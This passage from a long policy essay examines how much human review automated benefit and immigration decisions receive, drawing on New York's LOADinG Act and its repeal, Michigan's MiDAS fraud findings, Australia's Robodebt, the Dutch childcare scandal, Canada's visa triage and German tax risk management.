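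If AI speeds up the searching and summarizing that come before a decision, but an official still needs 12 minutes to review each file, review will take up a growing share of the total time, and managers will be more tempted to cut it. But the time saved could also be used for review. If those 20,000 civil servants really have 26 spare minutes a day, they could review all 200,000 of the invented agency's files in five working days. Whether an agency has enough staff for review therefore depends partly on how it uses the time AI frees.

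### Who bears the cost of waiting

A slow decision on a new application hurts the applicant. Someone who qualifies for $900 a month and waits three months for an official's decision has to get by without $2,700 in the meantime, even if the agency pays it later. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that 109,725 people died between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability appeal, and that about 48,000 went bankrupt while waiting between 2014 and 2019. Many were seriously ill or already poor, so the wait may not have caused the deaths or bankruptcies, but the figures show how vulnerable people in such a queue can be.

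When an agency proposes to stop an existing payment, it bears most of the cost of delay. The housing benefit claimant still receives her rent money while her file waits, and her employer's explanation may arrive in the meantime. Even a one-day wait costs the invented agency more than the officials' time, so an agency that wants to make per-case authorization cheaper should first shorten the queue.

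But delay can also hurt the recipient. If she really has stopped qualifying and the agency takes three months to decide, she may owe it $2,700 that she has already spent. The agency could limit this harm by telling her about the discrepancy at once, so that she can set money aside, or by not recovering payments she received only because of its backlog.

Refusals of new applications are also adverse decisions, but delaying them helps nobody. The applicant receives no benefit while she waits, and she usually can't appeal until she is refused. If the same officials handle refusals and decisions to stop existing benefits, they should probably take the refusals first. An agency that looks only at its budget will do the opposite, because each month's delay in stopping a benefit costs it $900, while delaying a refusal costs it nothing.

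### Staff cuts at the Agriculture Department

Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead, called a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. He said the department had neither the resources nor the contract support for it. Will quotes him as wanting AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us".

Rojas would let agents run without a person only if an agency had a good risk management framework, had analyzed its networks and had a well-protected buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside. He also wanted continuous monitoring, and said the country needed rules for AI like those it had made for railroads and nuclear energy.

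These conditions suit the security work Rojas was describing, because they limit what an agent can access and help staff notice when it misbehaves. They would not reveal that a benefits agent had misread a payslip, or prevent an agent that is only allowed to stop housing payments from stopping the wrong ones.

Ajay Phogat, the customs adviser who favored keeping humans in the loop, cited the threat AI poses to security. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult is still responsible for the consequences. This comparison is about responsibility and doesn't address Rojas's point that the staff are gone. Neither official gave figures for caseloads or minutes per case, so their disagreement doesn't show whether an agency has enough staff for human review of decisions about people.

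Staffing is also in dispute at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department has promised to keep human claims processors, but Robles reports that Democrats in Congress were worried about staffing levels there in July 2026. An agency can keep such a promise and still give each processor too many files to read.

### What New York enacted

The New York State Assembly's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, became law on 21 December 2024. It barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or in any way that materially affected a person's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare, unless the systems were subject to "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained in its use, and have the authority to approve, deny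 or modify its decisions.

The act's review requirement fell short of per-case authorization. The act defined review as oversight and control of "the automated decision-making process" and did not explicitly require a person to examine every decision or to do so before it took effect. An agency whose trained staff checked some decisions and stepped in when necessary could have claimed to comply. At the invented benefits agency, the act might therefore have required 29 officials or only a handful.

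The rule was due to take effect a year after signing, but the legislature repealed it within two months, so nobody had to decide between these readings. The table sets out the four laws.

| Law | Human review | Job protections |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Required for systems that affect benefits or rights, from December 2025 | State employees, for both existing and future duties |
| February 2025 | Repealed | State employees, for existing duties only, until July 2028 |
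| December 2025 | Mentioned only in the rules on impact assessments, from December 2026 | Extended to public schools and universities |
| February 2026 | Repealed | Extended to local governments, with everything expiring in July 2028 |

The first repeal was part of a deal. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature soon amends it on terms they have privately agreed with its leaders. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, she wrote that "changes were necessary" (Justin, 2024, *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*). She mentioned clearer disclosure rules and employees' bargaining rights, but her statement, as Justin quotes it, does not mention removing human review.

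The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2025) removed it, along with the impact assessments. Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who had sponsored the original act, introduced the amendment, and Hochul signed it on 14 February 2025, according to the legal newsletter Byte Back. The amended law required agencies to publish a list of the software they used for decisions about their own employees, such as hiring and promotion, and required the state to keep an inventory of AI systems that affect the public.

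According to the Manhattan Institute, Gonzalez's memo on the amendment referred to concerns that some of the original provisions were unnecessarily burdensome. The negotiations left little public record, so it is unclear whether the concerns were about the staff time for reviews, the impact assessments or something else.

State agencies also struggled with lighter duties. New York's policy on acceptable use of AI had been in force for over a year when the state comptroller's auditors reported on it in April 2025. They found that the state still lacked a working inventory of its AI systems and had no way of checking whether agencies met the policy's requirements for human oversight.

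Gonzalez tried again that month. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2025), as she introduced it, would have restored the original ban and extended it to local governments. But the legislature removed the ban before passing the bill. The final text, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2025), required an impact assessment for any tool "permitted under section five hundred two" and used with meaningful human review. Section 502 had originally contained the ban, but by then it only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. Read literally, the law required an assessment only from agencies that used human review.

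The bill passed the Senate 59 to 0 and the Assembly 143 to 2, and Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the state technology law* (2026), again introduced by Gonzalez, then repealed the whole article on automated decisions. The repeal became law on 13 February 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08831* (2026), ten months before the article would have taken effect.

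### The unions' reasons and the critics'

Sponsors and unions defended the LOADinG Act as a way to protect the public and jobs. In the New York State Assembly's announcement, *Assembly Passes First in the Nation Legislation to Provide Oversight and Assessment*, Assemblyman Steve Otis, the bill's sponsor in the lower house, said that humans had to remain in control so that systems did not produce "faulty, biased, or discriminatory outcomes". In the same announcement, the president of the Civil Service Employees Association said that AI would "supplement, not replace" public workers.

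*LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*, an October 2024 op-ed by Gonzalez and Mario Cilento, president of the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, gave examples of the harm they wanted to prevent. They wrote that 25 states relied on systems from the consulting firm Deloitte to manage Medicaid or other benefits, and that errors had led to wrongful denials and cancellations and had taken years and millions of dollars to fix. These errors are good reasons to check automated decisions, but they don't show that the act's loosely defined review would have caught them.

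The unions kept asking for human review after the first repeal, though they did not always understand the law correctly. In June 2025, New York State United Teachers (2025) supported the second bill partly because it believed the February amendment had made human review mandatory. The amendment had actually deleted that requirement. In a letter urging Hochul to sign the bill, Lyons (2025), the legislative director of the Public Employees Federation, cited errors and bias in existing AI systems. He also welcomed the ban on displacing workers or reducing their normal hours.

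By March 2025 Gonzalez was calling what remained a "worker justice piece of legislation", in City & State's *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda* (2025). She pointed out that federal employees were facing mass layoffs while agencies introduced AI. Most of the surviving provisions did concern public employees.

The Manhattan Institute draws a harsher conclusion from the same history, arguing that the law puts existing jobs ahead of the public, which gets slower services and higher taxes. The law bars an agency from transferring employees' existing duties to an AI system even if nobody loses a job or pay, so in the institute's view it prohibits AI where AI would save the most. The institute also notes that the job protections were added only three days before the legislature passed the original bill.

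*Unions Reprogram NYS to Do Less with More*, published in December 2024 by the Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, made a similar case. It noted that the number of state workers in office and clerical roles fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023. A law like this one in 1988 might have kept thousands of people in typing jobs. But the argument for automating typing has little bearing on whether to automate decisions to stop someone's income.

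The critics are right about the law's text, but their forecast has not been tested. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the law, though it noted that complaints can take a year or more to become public. Its main example of union resistance, a 2025 complaint about automated case entry at the Nassau County district attorney's office, was based on ordinary bargaining law.

The job protections may also keep people involved in benefit decisions as a side effect. If a New York caseworker now decides whether to stop a payment, the agency apparently can't hand that duty to an AI agent before July 2028. But the caseworker's union can enforce this much more easily than the claimant can, and the law sets no standard for how carefully the caseworker must read the file. The protections also don't cover duties that no employee performs yet, so an agency could probably have an agent make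 the decisions in a new program.

Using job protections to protect claimants takes a lot of staff time, because they cover favorable decisions too. If employees of the hypothetical agency had always made all 1,000,000 decisions, they would have to keep making them. At 12 minutes per decision, that would take about 143 officials, compared with 29 if the law required a person only for proposals to stop benefits.

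## What happened when agencies removed human decision-makers

New York repealed its review rules before they took effect, so it is unknown whether they would have protected claimants. Michigan and Australia offer better evidence because benefit agencies there removed officials from decisions and investigators later reviewed the results. Michigan's evidence is more useful than Australia's because its staff had handled some cases and left others to the computer.

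### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, known as MiDAS, in October 2013. A contractor had recommended automation partly to change an agency culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it "too punitive", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Under Michigan law, claimants commit fraud only if they mislead the agency intentionally. MiDAS produced a finding of fraud in five steps:

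1. It compared the weeks in which a person had drawn benefits with the wages that employers reported for each quarter.
2. If the employer had not broken the wages down by week, it spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in four weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned $400 in each of the next nine weeks too.
3. It sent a questionnaire to the person's online account or last known address. The form asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and offered a list of reasons for having claimed.
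4. It recorded intentional fraud if no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days by mail. It did the same if the person ticked "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed the claim, even if they denied giving false information.
5. It demanded the benefits back with a penalty of two or four times the amount, plus interest of 1 percent a month. If the person did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take tax refunds and part of their wages.

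The system could look back six years, so many of the questionnaires went to people who had found work long before and had no reason to check their accounts. It also could not determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

*New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015) describes two people who suffered from this. George Patterson, a millwright, had recorded every job and benefit payment in a ledger. The agency told him he owed $18,000 for fraud. He hired an attorney with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence against him. The agency then accused him again over the same period. David Vela, an electrician, learned of his case only when he began losing a quarter of his pay each week. The agency had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier.

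### What the staff did

The plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit first alleged that the agency had used almost no human review, but later dropped that claim. Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, though they could use the same decision trees as the computer when deciding a case.

Michelle Davison's case shows how little human involvement could help. An examiner swore that he had made the fraud finding himself and that his manager had approved it. The agency had mailed a questionnaire to an address where she probably no longer lived, and a later letter to that address came back. In December 2014 she told the agency that she was staying at a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and it made the fraud finding in January 2015. She won a late appeal in 2017.

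In other cases, it is hard to tell who decided. An employee entered answers that Hyon Pak had given two years earlier and opened fraud cases against him. According to the log, an automatic process closed them about four hours later, but another employee swore that she had decided them. The forms did not show who had decided either, because each carried the name of the agency's director under the words "authorized by", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The director had approved the forms but had never seen most of the people who received them.

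### What the later reviews found

The agency and outside judges reviewed these findings several times. The table shows how many fraud findings the agency's own reviewers did not uphold.

| Cases | Number reviewed | Not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed cases that the agency took back from the judges, 2015 | 7,328 | 92 percent |
| First batch decided by computer, 2016 | 22,427 | 93 percent |
| First batch with staff involvement, to May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5 percent |
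| All unappealed cases decided by computer, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| All unappealed cases with staff involvement, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44 percent |

The first row comes from FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). Judges independently upheld the same share, 8 percent, of the fraud findings that came before them, according to the state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People who appeal usually have better cases than people who don't, so neither figure applies to everyone accused of fraud.

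Articles on the scandal, including Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, often give the 93 percent in the second row as the error rate for all of the system's findings. That figure covers only the first batch, in which reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). If that batch is part of the 40,195, the reviewers reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

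The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency ultimately overturned 43,928 of the 62,784 fraud findings, or 70 percent. Most of the people cleared of fraud had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. They may still have owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

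### Why the gap is not a clean test of human review

The last two rows of the table show a lower error rate with human involvement (44 percent, compared with 85 percent), but they can't show how many errors the staff caught. Suppose the computer proposes 100 fraud findings, of which 85 are wrong. If officials clear 73 of the wrongly accused people and confirm the other findings, 27 findings remain, of which 12 (44 percent) are wrong. Those officials caught 86 percent of the errors. But officials who cleared nobody could have the same 44 percent error rate if they received stronger cases. Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing how many people the staff cleared, and the agency reviewed only findings of fraud.

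The cases probably differed. The US Department of Labor found that most of the fraud cases it examined were processed automatically because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. The agency's reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, so the reversal rate for the computer's findings partly reflects how many claimants had not replied.

The staff's cases were mostly reversed for a different reason, which was that staff had followed a bad agency rule and averaged wages over a quarter. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, attributes 72 percent of the reversals in this group to that averaging. Reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not, so some of the accused may have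 been guilty. The remaining reversals amount to about 13 percent of the cases reviewed.

The labels "computer-decided" and "staff-handled" are also doubtful. The agency counted 64 percent of the cases in its final review as decided by computer, but the court records mention its estimate that only about 14.8 percent of the findings might have been fully automatic. A case could get either label depending on which steps a person had worked on.

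Finally, the agency was judging its own work. It may have judged software it had already switched off more harshly than its own employees or, with a federal lawsuit under way, given claimants in both groups the benefit of the doubt.

A real difference between the groups is still plausible, since a person who opens a file has a chance to notice a problem. But about 9,900 fraud findings in the 44 percent group didn't survive review, even though a member of staff had handled each case, and that is a very poor result for any office. Michigan is therefore stronger evidence against automatic fraud findings than for the kind of human involvement the agency had.

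### What changed after August 2015

The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. In August the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, stopped the automatic fraud findings after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month a federal official wrote to her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit.

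From then on, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). At the end of 2016, the Michigan Legislature put this into law with *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which bars the agency from basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy that a computer has identified. An employee or agent "must examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional before the agency finds fraud.

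This is one of the clearest examples of per-case authorization in any statute. Unlike Montana's law, it specifies when the person must act, and the word "independently" should rule out an employee who only follows the computer's decision tree. But it covers only findings of fraud. The agency can still hold a payment, or demand repayment without alleging fraud, before anyone has examined the facts.

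For benefit years from May 2017, the same law also requires the agency to get weekly wage information from the employer before it finds fraud over unreported earnings, and bars it from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits. When it settled an earlier federal lawsuit in February 2017, the agency promised to send fraud findings by mail as well as email and to delay collection during appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Michigan later cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent, as Kohl reports.

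The available figures show a very large change, but they don't all measure the same thing. The 2014 figure comes from News Sniffer's *Inside Michigan's faulty unemployment system that hit thousands with fraud*, and the later ones come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023).

| Year | Cases | Fraud penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nearly 27,000 fraud findings | About $57 million |
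| 2018 | 4,506 investigations opened | $36,756 |
| 2019 | 7,782 investigations opened | $372,250 |
| 2022 | 14,899 investigations opened | $3.9 million |
| 2023, to the agency's December reply | 30,938 investigations opened | $12.5 million |

The return of human decision-makers does not fully explain the collapse in penalties by 2018, because the state had also changed the evidence it required. Some real fraud presumably went unpunished. The agency told auditors that it cannot establish intentional fraud over wages when an employer refuses to provide weekly payroll records.

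There is also no good figure for how often staff got fraud findings wrong after the change. Judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's appealed decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers decisions of every kind and leaves out those that no one appealed.

Delays are easier to document. Nearly half of the cases that one type of data matching produced during the auditors' review period were still open at the end of 2022. They had been open for 316 days on average. The agency blamed the pandemic, which had raised weekly claims to as much as 77 times the usual number, and it hired dozens of temporary staff to catch up.

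The pandemic also exposed the gap in the 2016 law, since a person would decide each case, but only after payments had stopped. MiDAS flagged 340,000 claims as suspicious, and the state had 600 workers to review them, with 200 more in training, according to Deadline Detroit. At half an hour per claim, all 800 would have needed more than five weeks to finish. The head of the state's labor department admitted that many of the people affected were legitimate claimants "whose economic lifeline is now tied up".

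### The lawsuits and the payments

Michigan said in August 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. Democrats in the state legislature complained that this left out court costs and late-payment penalties, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The agency's fund for fraud penalties had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Some claimants had missed their chance to appeal because they never received notice. A lawyer for claimants told WDET in *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* that hundreds of cases remained unresolved even after the review, and that the agency was still contesting requests to reopen cases from people who had received no notice.

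A separate lawsuit in the state courts sought compensation for the harm the accusations had done to people's lives. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). This was more than eight years after the system's last automatic finding. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that about 3,000 people shared the money. That is roughly $6,700 each, before any legal fees. A 2019 state Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number who qualified.

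Claimants fared worse in the federal lawsuit. The district court saw strong evidence that the system's procedures had denied people basic due process. But it refused to let some 67,000 of them sue as a class, because some had received confusing notices and others none, and the amount of human input varied from case to case. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors, including the director whose name was on every form, were not liable, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (summarized in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

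In May 2025 a judge approved another settlement, for $55 million, over pandemic benefits (Legal Reader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025)). More than 23,000 people said the agency had asked them to repay money before it resolved their protests or appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025)). The requirement that a human make any finding of fraud gave them little protection, because the state can demand repayment without alleging fraud.

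### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on averaged wages. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26. Suppose a student has no work from July to December and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. In January he leaves benefits for a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and by the end of June he has earned A$26,000. Averaging gives him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, that income would have entitled him to only A$50 a fortnight. The system then calculates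 an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

Before the scheme, the department's data matching turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers had time to investigate about 20,000, so they took the ones that looked most serious. They could ask the person for payslips and require an employer to produce its records. When the automated version began in 2016, the department wrote to people telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the system used the average. The number of investigations rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

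The averaging rule was unlawful whether a person or a computer applied it. The law required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't satisfy it. During the scheme's first year, officers applied the average by hand when they had nothing better, and the debts they raised had no more legal basis than those the computer raised. An official who must authorize each debt, but whose manual says to divide annual income by 26, will still authorize unlawful debts.

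Removing the officers did two further kinds of harm. The department stopped collecting the evidence that would have shown the average to be wrong, and instead relied on people to provide evidence they often no longer had. It also removed the limit that officers' workload had placed on the number of debts. Even if officers had continued to investigate 20,000 cases a year and had wrongly averaged every one, they would have raised fewer than 90,000 debts over the life of the scheme. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. This comparison assumes the government would not have hired more officers, but the expected savings depended on not needing more. The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm.

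The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato. It repaid about A$751 million that it had collected, dropped the remaining debts, and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. Two mothers later told the Royal Commission that their sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. The commission also uncovered evidence of what officials had known about the scheme's legality, and the claimants' lawyers went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

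### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials stayed in the process, and the results were at least as bad for many families. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance toward childcare, and parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the authority took an all-or-nothing approach. If a family had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid the last €100 of its own share, officials could demand the whole €10,000 back.

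From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to help choose which applications to check. The model scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and employees reviewed those with the highest scores. A 2021 Amnesty International report found that these employees were not told why an application had scored high, and had to look for a reason themselves.

Much of the harm didn't depend on the algorithm. In 2014 officials who suspected a childminding agency of fraud stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it, before establishing whether those parents had done anything wrong. In 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate the parents, but her superiors didn't follow the advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019,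 when it decided that the law had allowed proportionate repayments.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

These officials lacked several of the conditions for meaningful review. They didn't know why the model had picked a family, and they believed, with the courts' support, that they had no power to reduce a demand. As in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, the process left officials no room for judgment, so involving them didn't add any. Palmen did look at the files and object in writing, which software would not have done in 2017, but an objection like hers protects families only if someone has to act on it.

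### How far the scandals count as evidence

These cases are known because they went badly wrong. Royal commissions don't investigate software that has correctly stopped payments for ten years, and few researchers study it. Nobody has a list of all automated benefit systems with their error rates, so we can't tell from the scandals how often such systems fail. Human mistakes are probably underrecorded too, because they are scattered across many offices and have many causes. For example, British officials had underpaid 134,000 pensioners before auditors added up the errors.

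The scandals are more useful for explaining why the damage was so large. The agencies in Michigan and Australia sent notices that many people never saw, assumed the worst when people didn't reply, and could pursue far more people than their staff could have investigated. An official with enough time and a duty to find the missing payslip would have interrupted all of this. The experiments on reviewers are better evidence of how many errors an ordinary official catches, because the experimenters knew which recommendations were wrong.

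None of these systems was an AI agent. MiDAS followed decision trees, and Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly wages. A current model given Patterson's ledger would probably detect that it contradicted the averaged wages, so such crude errors should be less common. But in each case the agency chose the rule, and an AI agent instructed to average wages may well do so despite the contradiction.

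Crude errors are also easier to repair. Thousands of Michigan's findings rested on an unanswered questionnaire, and the state could use its records to identify and reverse them all. An agent that weighs each file differently may make fewer mistakes, but reviewers would have to reopen the files one at a time to find them.

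## Rules that review fewer cases

Most governments that automate decisions don't have officials read every file. Some send officials only the possible refusals, some only the cases that look risky, and some only the cases where a person complains. All of these rules save staff time but leave some wrong decisions unreviewed.

### Canada's officers decide refusals

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using software on visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018 and extended it to other countries in 2022. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the software picks out routine applications and approves their eligibility, which includes whether the visitor is likely to leave on time. An officer then does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision, and can overturn the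 software's approval. An officer fully reviews every other application. The software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, though for some types of application it makes all the approval decisions alone.

The department adopted this rule by choice, since it rated the visa system at level II, where the Canadian directive doesn't require a human to make the final decision. Canada's immigration statute also lets an automated system make decisions, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). A later minister could therefore apparently drop the rule without asking Parliament. De Bellis reports in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* that Chinese law, by contrast, expressly forbids unfavorable decisions based solely on technology without human oversight.

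IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that simple applications get through the eligibility assessment 87 percent faster with the software. The figure covers one step for the easiest applications, so it doesn't show how much sooner the average applicant gets an answer. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that more than 7 million applications across several programs have been assessed this way.

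If the software fails to recognize a good application, the applicant waits longer but can still get the visa, because an officer then decides the case. The department checks for mistaken approvals by sending a share of the automatic approvals for full human review. But the rule does not address mistakes by officers, who make all the refusals.

Much of the criticism concerns those refusals. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file once software has flagged it as high-risk. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, based partly on released government documents, describes an early version of the software that sorted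 applications into low, medium and high risk.

The department has taken sensible steps to prevent this. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis of a file, and the department trains them not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. But an officer who has to assess someone's eligibility from scratch can presumably infer that the software did not approve it, and two minutes is very little time to read bank statements and an employer's letter.

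The software can also make some applicants wait longer because of unfairness in officers' past decisions. It gets some of its rules from patterns in those decisions, so people who resemble earlier successful applicants are more likely to get the quick route. In 2022 a parliamentary committee examined why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27 percent among French-speaking African applicants, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. That inquiry did not cover the visitor visa software, and New Canadian Media reports that no comparable independent review has examined whether the software's sorting produces uneven results.

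Applicants see little of this process. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's impact assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend had declared C$1,500, but an officer refused the visa partly because his finances were "insufficient". The study is good evidence that applicants are confused but weak evidence about the software, because only about 5 percent of some 3,200 posts clearly concerned these visas and the writers couldn't tell whether automation had affected their cases.

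Having an officer make the final decision can make the software harder to challenge. In *Haghshenas v. Canada*, an applicant argued that AI had helped refuse his work permit through Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that officers use to view many applications at once. The Federal Court rejected the argument because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The immigration department says Chinook contains no AI. Bellissimo (2026), an immigration lawyer, objects that such tools determine which information officers see and how they see it, no matter who signs the refusal. Mach (2026) reports in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* that a group of lawyers founded an organization in February 2026 to monitor the department's tools.

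A ban on automatic refusals also works only if officials get to everyone in the queue in time. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for humanitarian aid that ranks households for human review and may never reject one. Nobody has trained it on real data yet. If the money runs out before officials reach the end of the list, the remaining households get nothing, although no person or machine has refused them. Even an approval can come too late to be much better than a refusal, as when a visa arrives after the wedding it was needed for.

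### Selection by risk and at random in Germany

German tax offices decide which income tax returns an official needs to see. Since a reform in 2016, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code has let them assess a return entirely by computer, a rule that Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, treats as the tax counterpart of section 35a. A risk management system checks each return and sends doubtful ones to an official. The Fiscal Code sets minimum requirements for it:

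- Officials must examine whatever the system flags.
- Officials must be able to pick out other returns for a full examination.
- The system must select enough returns at random for officials to examine in full.
- The tax authorities must regularly check whether the system achieves its purpose.

The law would allow offices to automate most returns, but they automate far fewer. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the share of income tax cases processed fully automatically rose from 12.6 percent in 2022 to 15.9 percent in 2024, according to the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). The share reached 18 percent in 2025, according to an answer published by the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, in which the state also says it uses no AI for this.

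Even that share, about 747,000 cases in 2024, saves a lot of work. Checking those cases at 20 minutes each would have taken about 178 full-time officials. Kube notes that officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return, so the real saving was probably somewhat smaller.

The random selection is meant to find problems that the risk rules miss. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung*, a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office, says that officials who examine a randomly selected return must look beyond the points the system has flagged. The state used to select 3 percent of returns at random but cut this to 2 percent from the 2018 tax year, in line with the other states.

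Before the reform passed, Lutter and Kreth (2015), writing for the German judges' association, argued that secret instructions and unpublished risk rules would shift too much power from the legislature to the tax authorities. The authorities have a reason for secrecy, since a taxpayer who knew the threshold for checking a deduction could avoid a check by claiming slightly less. That reason is weaker at a benefits agency that uses risk rules to choose which proposals to stop benefits an official will check, because a claimant who learned how to trigger a check would only get the case reviewed by an official.

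The German experience is also of limited use for benefits because the likely mistakes are different. An automatic tax assessment usually accepts the figures on the taxpayer's own return, so the mistakes it lets through are mostly excessive or forgotten deductions. An AI agent that proposes to stop a housing benefit is contradicting the claimant. The agency would therefore have to select cases for review by the risk of a wrongful stop rather than the risk of losing money. Signs of that risk include one month of unusual earnings, a common surname or a recent letter in the file.

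Reviewing a random sample of cases is a good way to measure errors, but it corrects few of them. Suppose officials at the invented agency carefully examine 2,000 of the 200,000 proposed stops. If 5 percent are wrong, the officials will find about 100 errors and can estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point, but the other 9,900 or so wrong stops will go ahead. The sample would help more people if it revealed a common cause. If the agent's failure to recognize back pay accounted for 3,000 of the 10,000 errors, about 30 such cases would appear in the sample, enough for someone to notice the pattern and correct the agent's instructions. But a fault that affected only 50 people would have a 60 percent chance of not appearing in the sample.

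### Approval of the rules in Finland

Finland relies mainly on checking the rules before anyone uses them. In 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticized the country's tax administration for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Parliament later provided that basis for all public administration in legislation that took effect in May 2023.

An agency may now decide a case automatically if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already made the part of the decision that does. The software must follow processing rules that people have written in advance from the applicable law. Before the agency starts using an automated process, it must document and test the process, assign responsibility for it, and formally decide to deploy it. This deployment approval is more demanding than signing off on test results, because the rules themselves must be written down.

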